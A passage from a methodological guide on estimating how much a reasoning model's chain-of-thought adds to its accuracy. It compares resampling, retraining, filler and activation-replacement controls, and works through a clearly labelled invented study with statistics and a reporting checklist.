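Resampling takes far more compute than forcing one short answer at each sentence. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens and about 144 sentences. Continuing 100 times from each sentence, with about 2,100 tokens left on average, requires generating about 30 million tokens per trace.

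To compare kinds of sentences, an experimenter can collect many traces and generate only a few continuations from each sentence. Macar and colleagues did this with a model that screened résumés. For each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, they collected 500 traces, continued each one once from every sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. For one résumé, the sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" and others like it raised the share of positive decisions by 7.5 percentage points.

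Resampling cannot provide a trace without reasoning. When a sentence is resampled, its replacements are mostly other pieces of reasoning, so a small effect may mean only that the model had another good way to continue. Sampling can produce a shorter trace that follows the same plan, as in Wang and Reid's matched pairs, but that trace still contains reasoning.

A model might occasionally close its thinking block immediately. On questions where this happens fairly often, those runs would be an excellent answer-only control. But these questions would probably be the easiest ones for the model, so the result couldn't be extended to other questions. Resampling is suited to measuring the effect of one reasoning step, not the total effect of the chain of thought.

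### Remove and retrain

An experimenter can measure the effect of a whole trace against a familiar control by first training a model on that control. The idea comes from image-classification tests by Hooker and colleagues, who trained new networks on pictures with the same share of pixels blanked out.

The first test of the method used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. When the 12 uninformative features were removed first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone. The original model's early loss must have come from the disturbance to the model, since no useful information had been removed.

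Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one they set out to study. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still informative, because pixels that the new network needs were very likely useful to the old one. If accuracy doesn't fall, the old network may have ignored those pixels, or the new one may have found the same information elsewhere. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the method is biased towards blurry maps of which pixels matter.

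### Training on filler

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, an early application to reasoning traces, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested whether small models could learn to use filler through training.

Their main task, 3SUM, asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit when carries are ignored. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits and their second digits each add up to 10, which becomes 0 without the carry. The number of possible triples grows quickly with the length of the list, but a model can check different pairs at different positions in parallel.

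With lists of 12 items, a 34-million-parameter model trained to answer immediately reached 66%, which is close to guessing on this task. A model trained with dots reached 100%, even though the first model had five times as many passes through the data. To check whether the dots mattered, the researchers retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model to answer after fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots.

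The models also differed in their training data. Half of the second model's training examples contained written solutions instead of dots, and these solutions listed the sums of pairs, which a model can calculate in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Written solutions in which each step depended on the previous one also failed to help in eight of nine runs. These results show that a model can learn to do useful work at meaningless positions if its training examples demonstrate a suitable method. They did not show that existing models did this, but Greenblatt's tests later provided evidence of it in newer models.

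### Training on another problem's trace

A control can also be trained on well-formed traces with the wrong content. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and the solution. For the control, they shuffled the search records between mazes, so each record was still well formed but described a different maze.

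*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, from September 2026, did the same with generated grade-school mathematics problems and models with 124 million parameters. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and all arithmetic was modulo 23. Always answering 0 would have scored about 15%.

The models in both studies wrote their own traces when tested, so the irrelevant text was their own output and familiar from training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

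| Traces in training | Mazes of the trained type | Arithmetic, up to 15 operations | Arithmetic, exactly 15 | Arithmetic, 20 (harder than training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Swapped | 83.3 | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

For the mazes, the trace adds 69.9 points in total. Measured against the swapped traces, its content contributes −3.4 points, and what correct and swapped traces have in common contributes 73.3. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained on a second type of maze, swapped traces scored 89.1% and correct ones 56.2%. They conclude that consistent traces matter more for accuracy than meaningful ones.

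The arithmetic results suggest the opposite. On familiar problems, the model trained on swapped traces solved 82% after writing an irrelevant trace, while the model trained without traces solved 88%, so the swapped traces gave no benefit. Most of these problems were short, and the model trained on swapped traces solved nearly all of those with up to four operations. At exactly 15 operations, correct traces raised accuracy by 74 points over no trace and by 79 points over swapped traces.

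Neither study shows why the two tasks differ. The maze traces run to thousands of tokens, while the arithmetic ones are short, so the maze models had many more positions to compute in. Learning to predict thousands of search steps may also have taught them how mazes work, even though each record belonged to a different maze. In that case, part of the 73 points would come from the extra training and not from anything the model does while writing the trace. A model trained with equally long runs of dots would help separate these explanations.

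A control trace can lower accuracy even when the model was trained on traces of that kind. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also reports results for models trained on traces with all their words in random order. These models solved 66.6% of the familiar problems, 21 percentage points less than the model trained without traces. Scrambling only the opening 30% of the sentences left much of the benefit intact, and the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems. Training on partly scrambled traces therefore does not make them a content-free control.

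### A retrained model is a different model

These experiments compare models that learned different things. They show how well a network can learn to answer with a given kind of trace, but not how well an existing reasoning model would answer without its own. If an experimenter retrains a reasoning model to answer directly and compares it with the original, then

measured effect = true effect − accuracy gained in retraining.

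Suppose a model scores 80% with its trace and would score 45% without one if it were used to answering that way. If retraining also teaches it better ways to answer directly and raises the 45% to 60%, the measured effect of the trace is 20 points instead of 35. Poor retraining can instead damage the model and lower its score without a trace, which makes the trace look more valuable than it is. Because the error can go in either direction, the measured effect is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the trace's contribution.

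Training the model only briefly on the control format, with questions unlike those in the test, should teach it less about the task. The experimenter can train a second copy on normal traces for the same number of steps, then test both copies with and without a trace. If the copy trained on the control format still scores as well as the original when it reasons normally, the training probably did little damage, though it may have improved the model's direct answers.

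Solved examples in the prompt make a control more familiar to the model without changing its parameters. Some models have a built-in no-thinking mode, which is also a trained control and has the advantage of using the same parameters for the runs with and without thinking.

### Replacing the trace inside the network

A third approach keeps the text of the trace but changes the activations the model computes from it, which are lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. An experimenter can replace the activations at the trace's positions with activations from a run without a trace, then measure how much less probable the answer becomes.

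Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tried this in a pilot with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and eight questions. They also replaced the same number of randomly chosen activations outside the trace, to find out how much any replacement disturbs the model. Let D be the fall in the log probability of a fixed reference answer, counted as zero if the probability rises. Their score is

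influence = max(0, D(trace) − D(random)) / (D(trace) + D(random)).

If replacing the trace lowers the log probability by 3 and the random replacement lowers it by 1, the score is 0.5. If both lower it by 3, the score is 0, although the trace may still have mattered.

Four of the eight questions scored 0, including both factual ones, and the highest score was 0.56, on a logic question. This evidence is too thin to support Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' conclusion that answers often bypass the written reasoning. Even with the trace intact, the model gave every reference answer a probability below one in 200,000, so the scores measure changes in the probability of answers it would almost never have written in that form. The random replacements also had large effects on two of the questions that scored 0, which suggests that the answers to those questions were easily disturbed, not that the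 trace was unused.

The mixture of activations may be unfamiliar to the model. The activations at the question come from a run with a trace, and those at the trace come from a run without one. Each set comes from an ordinary run, but no ordinary run produces both. A run without a trace also has no positions that match those in the trace, so the experimenter has to decide which activations to copy where.

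Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show with a simple example that combining parts of a network's natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states all lie within a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. They also found that three common ways of changing activations in real models produce similarly unnatural states.

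Such a departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it. Otherwise it can activate parts of the network that normal inputs never use, and the model may give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the normal test sentences, and then changed the models' activations in various ways.

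The distance between the new activations and natural ones didn't identify which answers depended on a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model. A better test limited the activity of later neurons to the range seen in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. It worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but often failed when only their combination was unusual.

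How often this happens in unmodified models is uncertain. Liu and Chen found almost no sign of it in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful changes in one test depended on unusual later activity. The researchers had barred that test's search method from the most natural solution, so the figure is not a typical rate.

Blocking later tokens from attending to a sentence has a similar weakness. Bogdan and colleagues also did this, and acknowledged that it makes the model process unfamiliar information. The effects on later sentences correlated only modestly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average.

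An experimenter can make activation replacement less unusual by copying from a run on the same question with a sham trace of the same length. The positions then line up, as they did when Brauer and colleagues transplanted activations between rows of dots. Copying activations between two of the model's own correct traces of equal length is also a useful check. If that lowers accuracy too, then mixing activations from different runs is itself harmful, and missing reasoning can't account for all of the loss from the sham.

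## A complete study, from the question to the report

An invented study can show how these choices fit together. All of its numbers are fictional, including the results of the checks.

An experimenter wants to know how much the content of a reasoning model's traces adds to its accuracy in mathematics, compared with text of the same length that contains no reasoning about the problem. The experimenter also wants to estimate the total effect of reasoning. The model is open-weight, so the experimenter can write anything into its thinking block. Its developer also trained a no-thinking mode, which uses a separate marker instead of an empty block.

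The experimenter uses pilot runs to pick 400 questions of medium difficulty and leaves those runs out of the analysis. The experimenter then tests every question in seven conditions, or arms. The traces average about 600 tokens, so filler can match their length without becoming very long. Each prompt starts with ten solved examples in that arm's format, and the answer begins with the same supplied words in every arm. The experimenter deletes the line stating the answer from both the traces and their paraphrases so that the model can't copy it. In the pilot, this hardly changed accuracy.

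| Arm | Text between question and answer | Accuracy | Own trace minus this arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own trace | The model's reasoning | 78% | – |
| Paraphrase | The same steps in other words | 76% | 2 points |
| Counting | 1 2 3 and so on, as long as the trace | 50% | 28 points |
| No-thinking mode | None, using the developer's setting | 46% | 32 points |
| Fluent text | The model's trace for another question | 44% | 34 points |
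| Empty block | The two thinking markers only | 40% | 38 points |
| Dots | Dots, as long as the trace | 34% | 44 points |

The paraphrase still contains the reasoning. Measured against the five arms without the reasoning, the trace appears to contribute 28 to 44 points, depending on the control.

### Choosing the main control in advance

Someone who had already seen this table could find reasons to prefer almost any row, so before the main runs, the experimenter writes a plan that names one control for each question.

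*Recommendations for the development, implementation, and reporting of control interventions* (Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Vase and colleagues, 2023) presents the CoPPS statement, which gives guidance on controls for medical trials of therapies such as exercise and counselling. Its central principle is that a control should copy as much of the treatment as possible except the components under study. By that standard, fluent text is the natural control for content, because it resembles a trace more closely than counting does. But the statement also recommends testing each control in a pilot and making sure that it has no effect of its own on what is being studied. In the invented pilot, some answers after fluent text matched the borrowed problem, so the experimenter makes counting the main control for content and keeps fluent text as a second one. The no-thinking mode is the main control for the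 total effect.

The plan also excludes any arm with more than 10% malformed answers from estimates of either effect. Setting this limit beforehand prevents the experimenter from rejecting a control because its result is inconvenient.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) is a real example of such planning. Its researchers wrote down their main comparisons before running any of the main questions, in a plan dated 10 October and an amendment dated 11 October. They labelled the other comparisons exploratory.

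### The paired calculation

Because every question appears in both arms, the experimenter can count how often each combination of results occurred.

| | Right after counting | Wrong after counting |
|---|---|---|
| Right with own trace | 184 | 128 |
| Wrong with own trace | 16 | 72 |

The 256 questions with the same result in both arms contribute nothing to the difference, which is (128 − 16)/400, or 28 points. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the standard error for a comparison of this kind as

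SE = √[(b + c) − (c − b)²/n] / n,

where n is the number of questions, and b and c are the numbers that were right in only one arm. Here that is √(144 − 112²/400)/400, or 2.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 23 to 33 points.

Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 3.2 points. Pairing reduces it to 82% of that. In the cross-lingual study, the paired standard errors ranged from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones. Pairing helps most when both arms tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that the extra precision requires no additional data.

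The interval covers only random error, not any bias in the counting control.

### Interpreting the other arms

**Paraphrase.** The 2-point difference estimates the effect of the exact wording. Suppose the model answered 28 questions correctly only with the original and 20 only with the paraphrase. The interval then runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the wording may have no effect or a modest one. To claim that the two versions are equivalent, the experimenter must decide in advance how large a difference would still be negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds before testing. With a bound of 3 points, this study couldn't establish equivalence, because the interval extends to 5.4.

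**No-thinking mode and empty block.** These two arms are used to estimate the total effect. The trace raises accuracy by 32 points over the no-thinking mode, but 6% of the responses in that mode (24) contain a line of working. If all 24 were right only because of that working, accuracy without it would be 40%, and the effect would be 38 points.

With the empty block, the model writes almost no working, but 5% of its answers are malformed, compared with 1% in the no-thinking mode. If the 16 additional malformed answers would otherwise have been right, the 38-point difference would fall to 34. A total effect between 34 and 38 points is consistent with both arms, before allowing for random error. The true effect could still be as low as 32 points, because an unfamiliar block can also cause wrong answers that are well formed.

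Accuracy with the trace is 28 points higher than with the counting control and 34 points higher than with the fluent-text control. Part of the 6-point gap may come from copying. If 20 answers match the borrowed problem's answer and the model would otherwise have got half of those questions right, copying explains 2.5 points. The rest could arise because the model uses extra positions better when they contain numbers, or because the fluent text hurts accuracy in some other way. The experimenter reports both the 28-point and 34-point gains and names the control beside each.

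**Extra positions.** Counting scores 4 points above the no-thinking mode and 10 above the empty block. The smaller difference is the better guide, because the model knows the no-thinking mode from training, though the working that survives there may hide some of the benefit. Suppose 48 questions were right only after counting and 32 only in the no-thinking mode. The interval runs from −0.4 to 8.4 points, so the study can't tell whether extra positions help. Miller's formula for sample size shows what would be needed:

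n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where δ is the true difference and V is the variance of the difference on a single question. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With δ = 0.04 and V = 0.198, as here, the experimenter would need about 970 questions.

None of these arms gives the true contribution by itself, because a single accuracy figure combines the model's unaided ability, the accuracy lost to distribution shift, and the effect of any residual reasoning. Agreement between two controls doesn't prove that the estimate is right, since both might have the same bias.

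### Why the dots scored lowest

Dots scored 16 points below counting, although both are the same length and contain no reasoning. Brauer and colleagues found that dots, counting and the alphabet raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy by similar amounts on questions that add a number to a recalled fact. A gap this large needs an explanation, so the experimenter compares the two arms on four checks.

| Check | Counting | Dots |
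|---|---|---|
| Responses containing working | 1% | 1% |
| Malformed answers | 2% | 14% |
| Mean log-probability of the closing marker and the answer's opening words | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| Accuracy on 100 easy questions that need no working | 97% | 86% |

The first row shows that few, if any, responses after counting contained working. If many had, the counting score would have been too high, and dots might have been the better control.

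Malformed answers explain part of the gap. There are 48 more of them after dots. If the model would have answered half of those questions correctly, they account for 6 of the 16 points, and they can't account for more than 12.

The log-probabilities suggest a reason for the rest. The typical probability of a token in the ending is 74% after counting but 12% after dots, so the ending is evidently an unlikely continuation of the dots for the model. This doesn't show how many answers were lost as a result. The easy questions are better evidence, because the model loses 11 points on them even though they don't require reasoning. The 44-point figure therefore overestimates what the content adds. The dots condition also exceeds the plan's limit on malformed answers, but it stays in the published table.

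If the checks had come out clean, the same gap could have meant that counting helps this model more than dots do. Brauer and colleagues saw a smaller gap of this kind when Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler. On systems of equations, it scored 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% after 25 dots and 45.8% after 25 counting tokens. These scores cover only the attempts in which it produced the filler as asked, so selection may have affected them.

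### Repeated answers

A model that samples its words can answer the same question differently each time. In the retest for *Calculation and rejection diverge*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in the first run and 8 in the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. Some of the 144 changed answers in the invented study must also come from sampling rather than the control. Running the own-trace arm twice would show how many changes to expect from sampling alone.

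*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Only prediction noise shrinks when the model answers each question several times. In the invented study, the difference on a single question has a variance of 0.28, and we can suppose that 0.16 of that is prediction noise. With four answers per question in each arm, the variance falls to 0.12 + 0.16/4 = 0.16, and the standard error of the main result falls from 2.7 to 2.0 points. Testing four times as many questions once each would take about the same computation and reduce the standard error to 1.3 points. Repeated answers are most useful when the experimenter has run out of suitable questions.

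The four answers to each question need to be averaged before the calculation, because treating them as 1,600 independent results would make the interval too narrow. The same applies to several borrowed traces or paraphrases of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, so all versions of a question stay together. Questions can also be related to each other. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

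Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove prediction noise, because this can change the quantity being measured. At temperature zero, a model always chooses its most probable token. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true/false questions varies evenly from one third to 1. It scores 67% on average at the normal temperature and 75% at zero, because at zero it always answers correctly when its chance of being right was above one half.

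### Correcting for many fillers

Suppose the experimenter had tried 17 fillers, as Baherwani and colleagues did, and that none had any real effect. If the 17 tests were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which *C2-Faith* (2026) describes as dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05 and 17 tests, each p-value would have to be below about 0.003. The Holm method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/17, the next smallest with 0.05/16, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge* applies the Holm method twice, once to all 40 of its tests and once to the 28 planned ones, so a reader can see whether a planned result depends on leaving the exploratory tests out of the count.

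The estimated effect can still be biased after the p-values are corrected. If each filler's score has an independent random error of about 2 points, the best of 17 equally good fillers will on average look 3.6 points better than it is. Using that filler as the control makes the trace look less valuable than it is, while using the worst one makes it look more valuable. The experimenter avoids both errors by using pilot questions to choose the filler. As another precaution, Baherwani and colleagues gave more weight to effects that recurred across several settings than to any single comparison.

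### Arms for a small and a larger budget

Once the traces exist, most controls need little additional computation. Generating 400 traces of 600 tokens each takes 240,000 tokens, while 400 forced answers of ten tokens each take 4,000, although the model also has to read the inserted text. Paraphrases are an exception, because a second model has to write another 240,000 tokens. The other controls mainly require the experimenter's time to build and check.

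| Arm | Small budget | Larger budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own trace | Yes | Yes | The run to explain |
| No-thinking mode, or a prefilled answer if there is none | Yes | Yes | Total effect |
| Counting filler, with examples | Yes | Yes | Content at equal length |
| Own trace, run again | 100 questions | Yes | Changes due to sampling |
| Empty block with a prefilled answer | No | Yes | A second estimate of the total effect |
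| Fluent text of two kinds | No | Yes | A second estimate of the content effect |
| A different filler | No | Yes | Harm specific to one filler |
| Counting placed before the question | No | Yes | Benefit of extra positions |
| A correct solution | No | Yes | Whether the questions can show an effect |
| Paraphrase | No | Only if wording is in question | Effect of exact wording |

Someone who can run only two arms should keep the model's own trace and the control that fits the main question. A smaller set of questions is often enough. With 100 questions, the standard error of the main result would be about 5 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 28 points but not one of 4.

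The small set requires a model that accepts prefills. For a closed model that doesn't, the experimenter can use the built-in no-thinking mode, if it has one, and put the filler in the user's message. The counting arm then no longer stands in for the trace.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can't judge a control that a paper barely describes. *TIDieR-Placebo* (Howick, Webster and colleagues, 2020) introduced a 13-item checklist for placebo and sham treatments after earlier reviews had found poor reporting. In one of those reviews, only 8.2% of drug trials and 26.7% of other trials described the placebo adequately.

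Howick and colleagues describe some trials of the flu drug oseltamivir in which the placebo contained dehydrocholic acid, presumably to imitate the drug's bitter taste. That acid can upset the stomach, so the trials may have underestimated the drug's stomach side effects. Filler text can do similar unnoticed harm, and readers can check for it only if the report includes the exact text.

Under the checklist, researchers should describe the placebo alongside the treatment and report any changes made during the trial, how faithfully staff delivered the placebo, and the result of any test of blinding. Published trials often omit these points. *Descriptions of sham acupuncture in randomised controlled trials* examined 609 trials and found that 15.8% reported a test of blinding. None reported changes to the sham or how faithfully practitioners delivered it. The CoPPS statement keeps all 13 checklist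 items and adds seven.

A study of reasoning traces needs to report details that a medical trial doesn't, such as where the model ran. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B on the same multiplication problems, with ten examples and no filler, and it scored 90.6% on their own machines and 99.3% through a commercial service. An experimenter who ran the trace in one place and the control in the other could mistake such a gap for an effect of reasoning.

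The checklist below adapts the medical items, and its last column fills them in for the invented study's main comparison.

| Item | What to report | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The effect, as a difference between two named arms | Own trace minus counting of equal length |
| Reason for the control | What it keeps from the trace and what it removes | Keeps the token positions, removes the working |
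| Exact text | All prompts, examples, markers and inserted text, or the code that produces them | Full prompts and code published |
| Placement | Where the text goes, and what comes before and after it | Inside the thinking block, with the same ending in both arms |
| Model and settings | Version, host, numerical precision, temperature and token limit | One local copy, temperature 1 in both arms |
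| Length | Tokens per question in each arm | Within 5% of each trace |
| Questions | Number, method of selection, and accuracy without a trace | 400, chosen in separate runs, 46% without a trace |
| Plan and changes | Main comparison, date of the plan, and later changes | Plan written before the main runs, no changes |
| Delivery | Share of responses with leftover working, malformed answers, or an end forced by the token limit | 1%, 2% and 0% after counting |
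| Familiarity and recognition | Log-probabilities compared with the model's own traces, and a test of whether it notices the edit | −0.3 for the ending, compared with −0.1 after its own trace; detection at chance |
| Result | Accuracy in every arm tried, both counts of changed answers, and the interval | 78% and 50%; 128 and 16; 28 points (23 to 33) |
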